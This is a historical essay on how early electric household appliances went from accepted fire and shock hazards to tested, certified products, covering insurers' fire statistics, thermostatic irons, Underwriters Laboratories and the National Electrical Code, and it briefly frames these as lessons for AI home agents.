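# How early household machines went from accepted danger to certified safety, and what carries over to AI agents in the home

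## The dangers of early household machines and why people put up with them

Electric irons, fans, heaters and other powered machines began to enter homes in North America and Europe after about 1880. Early models could electrocute a user or set fire to a house when a wire frayed or someone forgot to switch them off. Over the next hundred years, insurers, engineers, testing laboratories, courts and legislatures changed what manufacturers could sell. By about 1980, a typical appliance had to pass tests set out in written safety standards before it was sold, and it carried a mark to show that it had passed. Homes are now getting software and robots that use AI models to choose and carry out actions, such as unlocking a door or moving objects. Whether the older safeguards could work for these machines depends on how those safeguards developed. In the first few decades there were hardly any.

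### What came into the house, and when

Morrison's *Ninety Years of U.S. Household Energy History* (1992) estimates that coal and wood supplied 99 percent of the energy American households used in 1900. Electricity arrived first as light. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in September 1882 with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Machines followed slowly. The electric table fan that Schuyler Wheeler built in 1882 had an exposed motor and two unguarded metal blades that turned 2,000 times a minute, a design that a historian quoted in Design Stories' *Evolution of Fan and Electrical Safety* calls frightening. Irons, coffee makers and toasters reached buyers only in the 1890s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Electrification, Household*. By 1912, the power companies'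 trade association was recommending appliances for every room of a well-off house, including corn poppers, foot warmers, nursery milk warmers and even a "sweating blanket" for pneumonia, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home*. Gas cookers, water heaters and room heaters brought a separate danger, because leaking or badly burnt gas can suffocate people.

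At first, most families lacked the wiring to use the electrical goods. The history lecture slides *The System Builders* report that 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 16 percent in 1912 and 34.7 percent in 1920. Two other sources are consistent with these figures. In *Technology as Freedom*, the historian Ronald Tobey (1997) estimated from sales data that in April 1922 there were 60 flatirons per 100 homes with electricity and 26.6 per 100 homes overall, which implies that about 44 percent of homes had electricity. The 1940 census, the first to ask about lighting, found electric light in 78.7 percent of homes. Irons were far more common than any other appliance Tobey tracked. For 1922, he estimated 13.5 vacuum cleaners and about ten washing machines per 100 homes, and one refrigerator per thousand.

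These homes were wired for little besides lamps. *Some Help with Dating Your Lamps and Outfits*, a collectors' guide to old Christmas lights, explains that a room often had one socket, in the ceiling, and any other device had to draw its current from there. The householder unscrewed the bulb and screwed in an attachment plug, which Harvey Hubbell had designed for Edison's lamp sockets. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Classic US outlets based on Edison screw lamp sockets* shows examples, along with lamp sockets that had one or two outlets built in. The iron therefore drew its current through the light fixture's thin wires, which had not been planned for that load.

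### How electricity injures people

In January 1918 the US Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, tried to explain all this to ordinary families in *Safety for the Household*. The 127-page circular cost 15 cents and had chapters on electricity, lightning, gas, fire and household chemicals. *Safety for the Household* compares electricity in a wire to water in a garden hose. Voltage is like the water pressure, and current, measured in amperes, is like the amount of water flowing.

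Unlike water, which runs out of an open hose, electric current flows only around a complete loop, or circuit, from the supply and back to it. Someone who touches a live wire and nothing else comes to no harm, because a shock happens only when the body completes that loop.

The earth can be part of that loop. Electricians commonly connected one of the two house wires to the ground, often through a water pipe, so that a fault outside could not push the high voltage of the street lines into the house. This connection also lets current return to the supply through the soil and anything in good contact with it, such as a tap, a radiator or a damp concrete floor. If the insulation on a wire inside a brass lamp wears through and the copper touches the brass, the lamp still works and looks no different. But a woman who turns it on with one hand while touching a water tap with the other closes the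 loop, and current passes up one arm, through her chest and down the other arm into the pipe. The Bureau warned on the first page of its text that this "may result in instant death" and that few people knew it.

The severity of a shock depends on the voltage, the area of skin in contact, whether the skin is wet, and the current's path through the body. Current that passes between two fingers of one hand usually does only local damage, but current that passes from hand to hand may cross the heart. The Bureau wrote that a lineman with dry, calloused hands might safely handle a wire that would kill a child, or would kill the lineman himself if it touched his damp wrist.

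Another kind of fault is a short circuit, in which two wires touch directly. The current bypasses the lamp or motor that would normally limit it, and the wires overheat. A fuse guards against this with a strip of metal that melts and breaks the circuit when the current exceeds a set value. Running too many appliances on one circuit also blows the fuse. An iron on a 110-volt supply took about 5 amperes, half of what the largest permissible fuse for an ordinary house circuit allowed. When fuses kept blowing, some householders fitted bigger ones that no longer protected the wires, sometimes on the advice of people who, according to the Bureau, cared more about selling appliances and current than about safety.

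Even the right fuse does not protect the woman at the tap, because well under one ampere through the chest can stop a heart, and a 10-ampere fuse lets that much current pass.

### Hazards, standards and codes

Engineers and regulators use some terms more strictly than everyday speech does. A *hazard* is a feature of a machine that can injure someone or start a fire, such as the live brass of the faulty lamp. *Risk* combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. The lamp is a greater risk in a bathroom than in a bedroom because the skin is wet and the pipes are close. An *accepted danger* is a hazard that buyers, makers and officials know about, at least roughly, but do not require anyone to remove.

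A *safety standard* is a written set of requirements and tests that a type of product must meet. A *code* is a set of rules for installing equipment in buildings, which a city or state can adopt as law. In 1918 the United States already had a wiring code, published by the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurance companies. *Certification*, which American laboratories also call listing, is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product meets a standard. The Bureau advised householders to prefer devices that "a competent authority" had tested, but they did not have to follow the advice.

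### Fear came before tolerance

Early household electricity caused a good deal of alarm in Britain. In 1881 a workman was accidentally electrocuted at Hatfield House, the country seat of Lord Salisbury, a leading Conservative politician who had put in his own electric light. A newspaper writer in March 1882 imagined firemen "struck dead as they cross the threshold" of a burning house by touching a broken wire (Papers Past). In *Domesticating Electricity* (2008), the historian Graeme Gooday shows that non-experts treated electricity as a threat to the home. He observes in the chapter *Electricity as Danger* that Victorians read about railway crashes, gas fires and boiler explosions every day, so they were hardly surprised by another form of accidental death, but were disturbed by bringing this one into the house. Moore (2020) adds that women worried about how the new energy supplies would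 affect their health and looks.

Rivalry between the gas and electricity industries may have fed some of the fear of electricity. In their 1899 textbook on electricity supply, Gay and Yeaman accused the gas interests of doing all they could to prejudice the public, using the Hatfield death as an example. They were writing from the electrical side, so their accusation is weak evidence of what gas companies did.

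Promoters of electricity also campaigned to reassure the public, as Gooday describes in the chapter *Electricity as Safety*. In *The Alleged Danger of Electric Lighting* (1882), Edward Johnson, a manager of Edison's lighting business, wrote to the London Advertiser to answer the Hatfield scare. Robert Hammond's *The Electric Light in Our Homes* included an illustrated experiment to show the "Harmlessness of Low Tension Currents", meaning low-voltage currents. Arthur Guy wrote a handbook in 1889 to "allay the fears and conquer the prejudices" of people who hesitated. Lord Salisbury also helped, despite the death on his estate. Gooday and Harrison Moore argue in *Networks of Power?* (2021) that aristocrats who gave balls and dinners under electric light made other people want it. The reassurance was partly right. Low voltages are safer, and the Bureau of Standards later relied on this point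 too. But the Bureau also recorded that a man in Utah died in his bath in 1915 while holding a running electric vibrator, presumably on ordinary house current.

It is hard to say how many people refused electricity out of fear. British homes used very little of it on the eve of the First World War, barely more than in 1895. The design historian Adrian Forty, cited by Gooday and Harrison Moore, attributes this to the price of current and the cost of wiring a house as well as fear. Edison's company in London matched the price of gas for a time, at a loss, but its customers still preferred gas. Price is therefore not a complete explanation, though habit or convenience could explain those customers' choice as easily as fear.

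The White House got electric light in 1891, but President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so nervous about it that they had the staff work the switches and take the risk.

### Why people who knew of the danger lived with it

By 1918 the Bureau of Standards called electricity "undoubtedly the safest available agency" for producing light, heat and power, even though it listed pages of fatal hazards. Its main argument was that candles, oil lamps, acetylene and gasoline all put a flame or a store of fuel inside the house, and electric light removed both, along with the matches. This is a good argument for electric lamps, since open fires had injured people for generations. The University of Birmingham's *At Home* describes small British working-class homes where a fire burned at all hours for heat, cooking and drying clothes, and children were often the victims. However, the Bureau's chapter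 on electricity gives no rate of injury per home for electricity or the alternatives, so its readers had to take the ranking on trust.

Many early appliances were more dangerous than what they replaced. The electric heating pad replaced the hot-water bottle, which posed no fire risk. The Bureau wrote that inspectors had reported fires and injuries from pads and heated quilts, and that insurance companies discouraged their use. Toys that ran from the house supply replaced toys that used dry batteries, which the Bureau called entirely safe, and vacuum cleaners replaced brooms. People accepted a new danger for the sake of convenience, and the good record of electric light may have made other appliances seem safer than they were.

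The danger was also invisible, and experience taught people the wrong lesson about it. A hot stove burns everyone who touches it, but a faulty lamp might give someone with dry hands a tingle ten times, then kill them on the eleventh touch, when their hands were wet. In *Risk*, the historian Arwen Mohun (2013) describes an older American way of handling danger that relied on ordinary experience and common sense. Both failed with electricity. But the danger's invisibility explains why people were unaware of it better than why they accepted it. Families who did not know about the lamp and the tap were not tolerating anything, while officials and at least some of the trade did know and let the sale of such lamps go on.

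Officials were patient partly because the remedy was not ready. The Bureau wrote that connecting the metal parts of lamps and appliances to the earth would remove the danger from them, but this was not yet feasible in many houses, and cords with an extra wire for the purpose had hardly reached the market.

Another explanation is that the accidents were scattered. The Bureau described 29 typical ones, nearly all from 1915, involving people such as a cotton-mill worker in New England, a laundress in Illinois and a boy in Iowa. More than half happened outdoors, at poles, overhead lines or fallen wires, and only six involved a lamp or an appliance in use indoors. A family that lost someone this way had no reason to connect the death with another one three states away. The Hatfield case supports this explanation. Gooday and Harrison Moore found that it caused far more lasting worry than other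 electrocutions of British workmen at the time, and it stood out because it happened at a famous house.

Blaming the victim was probably the main reason the machines stayed as they were. The respectable form of this habit was "safety first", a nationwide movement that taught carefulness through factories, schools and the press. Mohun places the movement within a longer change, in which shocking industrial accidents led experts to preach a "gospel of safety" and their advice gradually replaced common sense. The Bureau wrote its circular to support the movement, and held that alertness, skill and self-reliance would do more for safety than any volume of rules. Some people plainly did need to be taught to be careful. A 13-year-old boy in Iowa, for example, died after pushing a wire into a transformer to show a friend that he could stand the shock. In Britain, the Children Act of 1908 went further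 by allowing the authorities to prosecute parents whose child died of burns in a home without a fireguard.

The Bureau applied the same reasoning when the machine was at fault. In May 1915 a woman died when she took hold of a vacuum cleaner while answering the telephone. A defective switch had made its frame live. Her servant had felt a slight shock from it shortly before and had told her, and she had picked it up to show that there was nothing to fear. The Bureau filed the death under neglect of safety precautions, commenting that she "should have heeded the servant's warning", and did not mention the switch's maker there. Elsewhere in the circular, though, it described electric stoves with poorly insulated frames and Christmas-tree lights with insulation thick enough for batteries but not for house current, and it complained of ignorant and unscrupulous dealers. It advised people to buy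 from a responsible dealer and, when in doubt, to ask for an inspection.

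## Counting the harm and deciding who was to blame

In 1918 the Bureau of Standards described 29 electrical accidents, but its list didn't show how many others there were. To find out, someone had to gather reports from the whole country and sort them by cause. Fire insurers were well placed to do this because every insured family that lost property in a fire had a reason to report it. The insurers' count drew attention to small heating appliances, above all the electric iron.

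### How an iron started a fire

Irons seldom electrocuted people. The Bureau of Standards explained in the 1932 edition of its circular that the metal most likely to be live was usually too hot to hold for long. The greater danger was an iron left on.

Early electric irons had no way of limiting their own heat. *The Electric Flat Iron*, a chapter from an old household manual, describes a coil of resistance wire wound on mica, a mineral that insulates and withstands heat. A six-pound iron used about 550 watts for as long as it was connected. While someone was ironing, the damp cloth carried much of the heat away. When they stopped, the iron kept getting hotter. In *Electrical Fire Hazards*, a course of lectures for insurance staff in Hartford, Connecticut, Day (1918) warned that an iron left connected but idle would be red-hot in ten to twenty minutes.

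Switching off an electric iron at the lamp socket made a flash that soon burned out the socket's switch. Makers advised people to pull the connector off the iron instead, though many irons came with a special switch.

### Thirty thousand fires a year

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which published the wiring code, set up an Actuarial Bureau in 1915 to collect figures on fires. In *Statistics of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*, Finnegan traces the plan to a May 1912 circular in which New York's insurance superintendent asked companies for their records since 1900. The adjuster who settled a claim filled in a standard form that included the cause of the fire, and the member companies sent the forms to the Bureau.

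Later the Board issued a warning, which a Utah newspaper printed as *30,000 Fires from a New Form of Carelessness*. In one day, the Bureau had noticed about 100 fires from small electric devices, including pressing irons, curling irons, toasters, heating pads and plate warmers, among some 2,000 reported losses. The Board estimated that such devices were causing "30,000 or more" fires a year.

The Board did not show its calculation, but 100 fires a day over 300 working days comes to exactly 30,000. Over 365 days it would be 36,500.

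The figure of 2,000 can be checked against *Burning Our Wealth*, another newspaper item, which describes the Board's record for 1915 to 1919. That record took 108 employees to compile and put total losses at $1,416,375,845. The number of fires is garbled in the surviving copy but was probably 3,500,000, or about 1,900 a day. The Bureau had therefore picked a day with an ordinary number of reports.

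The count of 100 is much less reliable. Even if nothing unusual happened that day, chance could easily move such a count by 20 either way, which would put the yearly figure anywhere from 24,000 to 36,000. The Bureau's reason for choosing that day also matters. If a clerk noticed it because irons and toasters kept turning up, the day was probably worse than average.

The estimate also depended on the judgment of adjusters, who arrived after the fire. An iron in the ashes of an ironing board was an obvious explanation. The forms recorded losses rather than fires, so a fire that damaged two families' property, or property insured with two companies, could probably be counted more than once. But the Bureau received no reports of fires in homes that were uninsured or insured by other companies. The published figures don't show which of these errors was larger. The number is best read as "tens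 of thousands", which is still far more than a list of typical accidents would suggest.

### The electrical industry's reply

The Board later named electricity as the chief cause of fire losses, which the Society for Electrical Development, a group that promoted electricity, disputed. The Society's investigator, Reginald Trautschold, published a count in the trade journal *Electrical World*, and newspapers summarized it under the headline *Can Cut Down Fire Losses*. The count covered 138,553 fires in 1919 in 345 cities with about 28.4 million people, and 3,508 of those fires were "apparently of electric origin".

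The newspapers gave this share as 2.57 percent, but 3,508 divided by 138,553 is 2.53 percent. The difference doesn't affect the argument. At least two printings have the same wrong figure, so the mistake probably came from the text they copied.

The gap between the two sides is much larger than that. The United States had about 106 million people in 1920. At these cities' rate, the whole country would have had about 517,000 fires a year, 13,000 of them electrical. The Board's total of about 700,000 a year is not wildly different. But the Board blamed 5 percent of fires on small appliances alone, while the Society's 2.53 percent covered all electrical causes, including house wiring.

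The most likely reason is that the two sides heard about different fires. Figures collected by city probably came from fire departments, which know only about the fires they attend. Trautschold himself said that irons usually caused little damage. A family that put out a burning ironing board with a bucket of water might never call the fire department but could still claim insurance for the board and the scorched floor. According to Finnegan, the Actuarial Bureau took reports on payments of every size in its early years.

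The Society's count was also a poor answer to the Board's charge. The Board had called electricity the chief cause of fire losses in dollars, but the Society replied with electricity's share of the number of fires. One large fire can cost more than hundreds of small ones. On the Board's figures for 1915 to 1919, the average fire cost about $405. Day shows photographs of a Boston house where an electric plate warmer started a fire that cost insurers $180,198.06, about as much as 445 average fires.

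### Both sides blamed the user

The insurers and the electrical industry disagreed about the numbers, but both blamed users for the fires. The Board wrote that most of the fires came from "nothing but carelessness on the part of the user". Trautschold blamed "careless disregard of quite obviously necessary precautions", and gave the forgotten iron as his example. Day thought the trouble with irons was "due entirely to use and management". Franklin Wentworth, the secretary of the National Fire Protection Association, wanted children to learn that a preventable fire was as serious an offense as throwing bread into the sea.

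Advice to the public took the same approach. One list, *"Don'ts" in Using Electrical Equipment*, told readers not to leave the iron connected while they telephoned, visited the neighbors or went to the grocery, and added that a fire department's trip to a smoking ironing board cost $100. In New Zealand, *Causes of Fires* (1919) included a "warning to housewives" about irons.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither side had anything to lose by blaming the user. The causes they assigned were also not always reliable. The Board used a plate-warmer fire at the Boston home of a former governor, Eben Draper, to illustrate its warning about carelessness. Day's photographs apparently show the same house, but he blames a "defective installation" in his caption. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the Board put it at $350,000 and an October 1909 press report, reproduced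 on the local history site Hope1842, gave $200,000.

People did leave irons on, but by a rough calculation, it took very little carelessness to cause 30,000 fires. Tobey's estimate for 1922 implies that American households, which numbered about 24 million in 1920, had about 6.5 million irons. If each household with an iron used it once a week, Americans ironed about 340 million times a year. Even if irons had caused all 30,000 fires, that would be one fire for every 11,000 or so sessions, and a person who ironed weekly would have started a fire about once every two centuries. Hardly anyone could learn from experience at that rate, and it seems unlikely that a newspaper warning could have made people reliable enough to prevent the remaining fires.

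### From the careless user to the bad iron

The engineers' first remedies helped users who were already paying attention. Day recommended that every iron have an approved stand to keep its hot face off cloth and wood. He also showed a fitting from the electrical manufacturer Crouse-Hinds with a switch, fuses and a small "tell-tale" lamp that glowed while current flowed to the iron.

McGuire and Emson (1954) reported in *The Fire Hazard of Domestic Ironing-Tables* that the iron rest on an ironing board could meet the 1953 British standard and still be a fire hazard. They found that a satisfactory rest had to have no wood under the base of the iron.

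A thermostat controls an iron's temperature without the user's attention, cutting off the current when the iron reaches a set temperature and restoring it when the iron cools. Most early thermostats wore out because they opened the circuit slowly, which let an arc form between the contacts and gradually ruin them. John Spencer, who had once tended a boiler in a Maine lumber camp, remembered that its round door snapped outward when the fire was hot and back when it cooled. According to TIME, he turned this into a thermostat with a small disc made of two metals that expand by different amounts. The disc bends suddenly at a certain temperature and breaks the circuit at once. Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, reportedly agreed to pay a million dollars for the patent and planned to use the device mainly in irons, coffee percolators and water heaters.

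Ingenium, Canada's national museum of science and technology, dates the first irons with temperature settings to 1917 and the first truly automatic adjustable iron to 1927. It also holds a Westinghouse "Adjust-o-matic" iron from about 1930, with patent dates from 1925 to 1928 and a knob marked low, medium and high. Proctor Silex credits its engineer Joseph Myers with an automatic iron in the 1920s. Several firms were evidently developing these irons at the same time, so it is hard to name a single inventor.

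Opinion began to shift before the automatic iron was on sale. In November 1922 F. R. Shepherd, the electrical inspector for New Zealand's fire underwriters, spoke to insurance officers in Wellington about the country's roughly 40,000 electric irons. A newspaper report, *Electrical Dangers*, quotes his view that the hazard would remain until someone sold a "fool proof" iron. Shepherd still thought irons would be safe if people switched them off, but he had noticed that many people did not, and he no longer expected them to.

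The Bureau of Standards moved in the same direction. Its 1918 circular called irons left on ironing boards the greatest recent cause of electrical fires, and its only remedy was to turn them off. The 1932 edition repeated the point about fires but added that automatic temperature control "greatly lessened" the hazard. Yet the same edition still blamed the user, captioning a photograph of an iron left on its board "Carelessness is indicated".

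Calling someone careless means saying that they skipped a precaution they could reasonably have taken. Before there was a durable thermostat, the only precaution against leaving an iron on was for the user to remember it. Afterwards, the manufacturer could prevent many of the same fires by fitting a thermostat. If Westinghouse really paid a million dollars for the patent and spread it over five million irons, the patent would have cost 20 cents an iron, plus the cost of making the part. The thermostat would work for years, even when a telephone call distracted the user. A manufacturer who left out this cheap precaution could now be called careless too.

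This argument depends heavily on the price of the remedy. The Board's warning had already mentioned that some manufacturers fitted "safety" devices and that a few were "fairly effective", yet the Board did not ask for them on every iron. Critics have little to demand when a remedy is expensive or soon wears out, but once a cheap and durable one exists, the old design looks negligent. Nobody thought it negligent when it was the only design on sale.

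By 1964 the new view was law in at least one state. The Wisconsin Industrial Commission's *Appliances* (1964), part of the state electrical code, required every household iron to have an approved means of limiting its temperature, but allowed a signal instead in workplaces. The commission did not explain the difference, but a warning light is useful only if someone is there to see it. The commission also required a stand for every iron, with or without a thermostat. An iron hot enough to press linen can still scorch what it rests on, and the requirement suggests that the commission did not trust the thermostat to prevent every fire.

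### What to count, what to divide by and who reports

The early dispute was over choices that everyone who later counted the harm also had to make, such as what to include. In 1957–58 British researchers ran a special survey of fires involving electrical equipment. Lustig (1960), in *Fire Hazards of Electrical Apparatus I Some Preliminary Analyses*, counted 9,385 reports, of which 6,489 concerned fires that began in appliances rather than in fixed wiring. The total was thus 45 percent higher than the figure for appliances alone. Cooking appliances started 1,406 of the appliance fires and space heaters 1,345. The problem of what to include has persisted. Babrauskas, writing about American fires in the early 2000s, gave the electrical share of fires in buildings as either 16 or 29 percent.

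A raw count also has to be divided by some measure of exposure. Homes had 57.1 percent of the British appliance fires but used less than a third of the electricity sold, so per unit of electricity they had at least 2.7 times as many appliance fires as all other users together. That may be a reason to make household appliances safer, but electricity sold is a crude measure of exposure, because a factory motor can use as much current as a street of irons. Fires per appliance, or per hour of use, would be a fairer comparison and could give a different ranking.

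The choice of who reports can change the count even more. In the early 1970s, *A Study of Fatal Residential Fires*, by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), put the number of home fires in the United States at some 700,000 a year. Later in the decade, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had the Census Bureau ask 33,856 households about their fires. The answers implied 5.6 million a year, eight times as many. Most of the difference is probably small fires that people put out themselves. The Actuarial Bureau, by contrast, had eventually stopped collecting most reports of payments under $100, which would have removed many iron fires from its figures even if irons were no safer.

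Surveys of families are also incomplete. In 1930 the Bureau of Standards and the North Carolina Federation of Women's Clubs asked club members about accidents at home. Members reported 469, about one for every 13 families, and 13 were fatal. That is 36 accidents for each death, while the Bureau cited a national estimate of at least 200 injuries per fatal accident. Perhaps the members forgot minor injuries or did not think them worth reporting. The published table sorted accidents by type, such as falls or burns, so a manufacturer could not have learned from it whether its product was involved.

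The CPSC runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, or NEISS, which was designed to supply that information. NEISS began in the early 1970s, soon after a federal commission published a national estimate of household injuries. The CPSC sorts American hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments into groups by size, with children's hospitals in a separate group, and draws a random sample from each group, about 100 hospitals in all. Staff read the emergency records and note each patient's age and injury, the product involved and a short account of what happened.

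Each case then gets a weight, roughly the number of similar cases nationwide that it represents. If the sample includes one in every 50 hospitals of a certain size, an injury treated at one of them counts as 50. The CPSC adjusts the weights when hospitals drop out or the total number of emergency visits changes, then adds them up to get a national estimate. Twenty-four iron burns, each weighted at 50, would become an estimate of 1,200 burns. That is about the smallest estimate the CPSC regards as reliable, so NEISS is much better at tracking common injuries than at spotting a rare defect.

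NEISS does not depend on what insurers, manufacturers or families choose to report, but it counts only people who reach an emergency department. It misses people who treat a burn at home or see their own doctor, and most people who die before reaching a hospital. It also misses fires that injure no one, which were the main complaint against the iron. It records that a product was involved in an injury, but not whether the product was at fault, so a child who trips over an iron's cord and an adult burned because of a faulty thermostat both count as iron injuries.

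## How fire insurers gained a reason to act

Fire insurers had been paying for tests of electrical equipment for more than twenty years by the time the National Board of Fire Underwriters opened its Actuarial Bureau in 1915. They began without good figures on electrical fires, but they knew they had to pay for each one and could not tell which customer would have the next.

### What bad wiring cost an insurer

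A fire insurer collects a yearly premium from many customers and pays the few whose buildings burn. It makes money only if it can judge roughly how many will burn, and electricity made that hard. The Associated Factory Mutual companies reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills they insured (Earley, 2021, *125 and Counting*).

An insurance agent could see a wooden roof or a stove too close to a wall, but electrical faults were harder to spot. In *The National Electrical Code*, an 1896 guide for insurance inspectors, the engineers Pierce and Richardson wrote that agents took the electrical hazard seriously and perhaps even overestimated it, but that recognizing it was "a difficult and often an unsolved problem". Some contractors made this worse by running wires under floors and behind switchboards in power stations, because hiding poor work was easier than doing good work.

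As an invented example, suppose an insurer insures 1,000 houses that have electric light. The wiring is sound in 900 of them, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of an electrical fire in a year. In the other 100 houses, the chance is one in 50. If a fire costs $1,000, the insurer should expect to pay $1 a year for each sound house and $20 for each bad one. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge every owner at least $2.90 a year for this risk.

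The insurer could refuse to cover any house with electricity, but it would lose 900 good customers. It could charge everyone the $2.90. Or it could inspect every house to find the bad ones, which would cost $1,000 at $1 a house. If the owners of the bad houses then repaired their wiring, the insurer would save $1,900 a year.

Charging everyone the average can lead to *adverse selection*, in which people who know they are a bad risk are more eager to buy insurance than people who know they are a good one. A premium of $2.90 is a bargain for a man who wired his own house and has seen a socket smoke. His neighbor, who hired a good electrician, pays nearly three times what her risk costs and may decide to go without insurance. If half the owners of sound houses leave, the average cost of insuring those who remain rises to about $4.45, which gives more owners of sound houses a reason to leave.

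Insurance can also cause *moral hazard*, where people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. A family might put off replacing worn wiring once it has a policy. The effect is probably weaker for a home than for a warehouse, because the family sleeps there. Adverse selection is also limited, because many householders knew no more than the insurer about the wires in their walls. But inspection could be worth its cost even if neither problem was serious, since a repaired fault saves the insurer money whether or not the owner knew about it.

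The insurer keeps those savings only while it charges the old premium. If competition lowers premiums, the customers benefit instead. Similarly, an insurer that expects more fires can charge more to cover them. Insurers therefore had more reason to prevent fires they had not foreseen than to prevent fires in general, and a new technology with no record was likely to cause many unforeseen fires.

### The Chicago World's Fair

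The World's Columbian Exposition, a world's fair held in Chicago in 1893, had more than 100,000 incandescent lamps in its Palace of Electricity. The builders had run the wiring close to walls faced with plaster and jute, a plant fiber that burns easily. Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the fair, and its authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), reports that the companies that were to insure the fair considered refusing in 1892. Daniel Burnham, the director of works, responded by strengthening the fair's fire department and water supply and planning stricter inspections.

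The Chicago insurers also asked their colleagues in Boston for an expert. They got William Merrill, an electrical engineer in his mid-twenties who inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He followed the fire patrols around the site and took notes on the wiring, the exhibits and the alarm system. The insurers then wrote the policies, "at least in part" because of his inspections.

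There is little evidence that Merrill's inspections helped to win the cover. For this claim, the Laboratories cite Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), an older book whose copyright they held. But Brearley's chapter on the laboratory's origins says only that Merrill came to inspect the fair's electrical installations and to solve some problems with Chicago's fire alarms. It mentions neither the threat to refuse cover nor the policies. For the threat and Burnham's response, the Laboratories cite the historian Scott Knowles's *The Disaster Experts* (2011). They acknowledge that his research was the basis for their own book, so the two accounts are not independent.

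The insurers also had a report on the buildings' construction, the fire department, the waterworks and the hoses. The fair's organizers issued it in November 1892 with the World's Columbian Commission's *World's Columbian Exposition, insurance diagram*. Brearley dates Merrill's arrival to 1893, the year after the report came out. Merrill's inspections probably helped, but Burnham's fire department and water supply may have mattered as much.

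Accounts of how well the precautions worked also differ. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair ran without a major electrical fire, while the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* describes repeated fires in the jute. Both can be true if the fires were small. The deadliest fire of the season, in the Cold Storage Building, killed twelve firemen, most of whom fell when a smokestack collapsed. Investigators blamed the smokestack's design.

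Insurers had unusual power over the fair because Burnham needed cover for a huge site by a fixed opening date. The sums at stake easily justified sending an engineer to inspect it. No insurer would send one to inspect a family's brass lamp, but an engineer could test one lamp of a given design and report the results to every company that insured houses where people might use that design.

### Why insurers paid for the laboratory together

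Merrill had already suggested a testing laboratory to the Boston Board, which turned him down. In Chicago he got a room for one on the third floor of a fire patrol station. According to Brearley, the equipment cost about $350 and the staff consisted of Merrill, one helper and a clerk. Local insurers funded the laboratory at first, with support from some electrical manufacturers. A regional association of insurers soon contributed too, followed by the National Board.

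Merrill signed the first official report on March 24, 1894. It covered an asbestos paper sold as insulation, which its maker claimed would neither burn nor absorb moisture. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof, but that asbestos could not be considered non-absorbent or an insulator. An inspector could not have discovered this by looking at the paper on a wall.

In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had much reason to pay alone. Suppose a company that insures 2 percent of the country's houses pays $40 and learns that a certain socket overheats. If the maker then corrects the socket, 98 percent of the benefit goes to houses that are uninsured or insured by rivals. The company could keep the result secret and turn away houses with that socket, but their owners would insure with a rival, and the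 maker would have little reason to change the design. If 100 companies share the cost, each pays 40 cents, and all of them can turn away houses with the socket, which gives the maker a stronger reason to correct it.

This may be why the Boston Board refused, since it would have paid for work that was useful to insurers everywhere. Brearley says only that its members "had not felt warranted" in going ahead. The Chicago insurers were just as local, but they had to deal with the fair's wiring and a troublesome alarm system.

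Sharing one laboratory also prevented contradictory results. In the 1890s insurers became concerned about generators of acetylene, a lighting gas, because the generators tended to explode. Engineers in Boston, Atlanta and Chicago studied them, and their reports conflicted. A manufacturer whose generator failed in one city could presumably have shown customers a better report from another. The National Board responded by concentrating testing in Chicago. Merrill's organization became a company, Underwriters' Laboratories, in 1901, and in 1903 the Board gave it money for a larger, fireproof building.

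In a letter of December 1916, Merrill wrote that he knew of no other business that had given a quarter of a million dollars to an enterprise "having the public welfare chiefly in mind". He was writing to C. F. Shallcross of the National Board, so he had reason to be generous with praise. The sum was also small for the insurance business. The Board's record of fire losses for 1915 to 1919 averages about $283 million a year, so $250,000 equaled about eight hours of losses. If the tests prevented even a thousandth of those losses, they repaid the contribution within a year.

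### One wiring code instead of several

Insurers also had to agree on what to ask of the people who installed wiring. By 1896 the United States had five sets of electrical rules, which Earley describes as incompatible, so a contractor could follow one and break another.

The electrical industry had its own complaints about changes to the rules. In March 1896, William Brophy told the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in New York that lighting companies and manufacturers had met representatives of 14 insurance organizations at Cape May, New Jersey, in 1890 and set up a joint bureau to write a national code. The bureau produced one, he said, but its president never called another meeting, so the electrical companies had no part in later changes. William McDevitt of the Philadelphia underwriters supported him, recalling that when he suggested inviting the lighting companies to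 an inspectors' meeting, some of the others objected. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the lighting companies' association, added that rule changes often forced its members to throw out stock.

On at least one important point, the insurers' rules were looser than the lighting companies' code. For the thickest wire in the tables, nearly half an inch across, the lighting companies allowed 175 amperes, while the National Board had raised the limit to 218. Arthur Kennelly, the engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower limit, told the conference that 175 amperes warmed the wire by about 18 degrees Fahrenheit and 218 amperes by about 25. He thought a wire was safe as long as a person could keep a hand closed around it, which on a summer day allowed a rise of 36 degrees. Both limits passed that test, and the higher one required less copper to carry the same current.

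The Factory Mutuals also considered raising their limit, but kept it at 175. The mill owners they insured also owned the companies, so the savings from fewer fires went back to them. That gave the mutuals a stronger reason for caution than ordinary insurers had. But the lighting companies, which did not insure anyone, used the same figure, so a single wire table is weak evidence about motives.

Earley quotes a speaker at the conference who warned that if people stopped building shops and putting in wires, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums". The speaker thought the London authorities had already held back the business there with overly cautious rules. The warning shows why an insurer would want safety rules that lead customers to wire their shops reasonably well and pay premiums, since it gains nothing if the cost of perfect wiring persuades them to stay with oil lamps.

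The conference assigned a committee of seven to draft the rules. Three members represented insurers, partly because Merrill had asked for the insurers' electrical association to have its own seat. The others came from the lighting companies, the street railways, the architects and the electrical engineers. Manufacturers could attend future conferences but could not vote on the rules. The committee sent its draft to about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, considered their comments and completed the 64-page National Electrical Code in 1897.

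Comparing the older codes, Merrill pointed out that the National Board's version italicized the word "approved" throughout, and he believed the italics marked what the Board had added to the lighting companies' text. A rule that calls for an approved socket is useful only if someone approves sockets, which Merrill's laboratory could do. The laboratory also needed rules that gave people a reason to care about its opinion.

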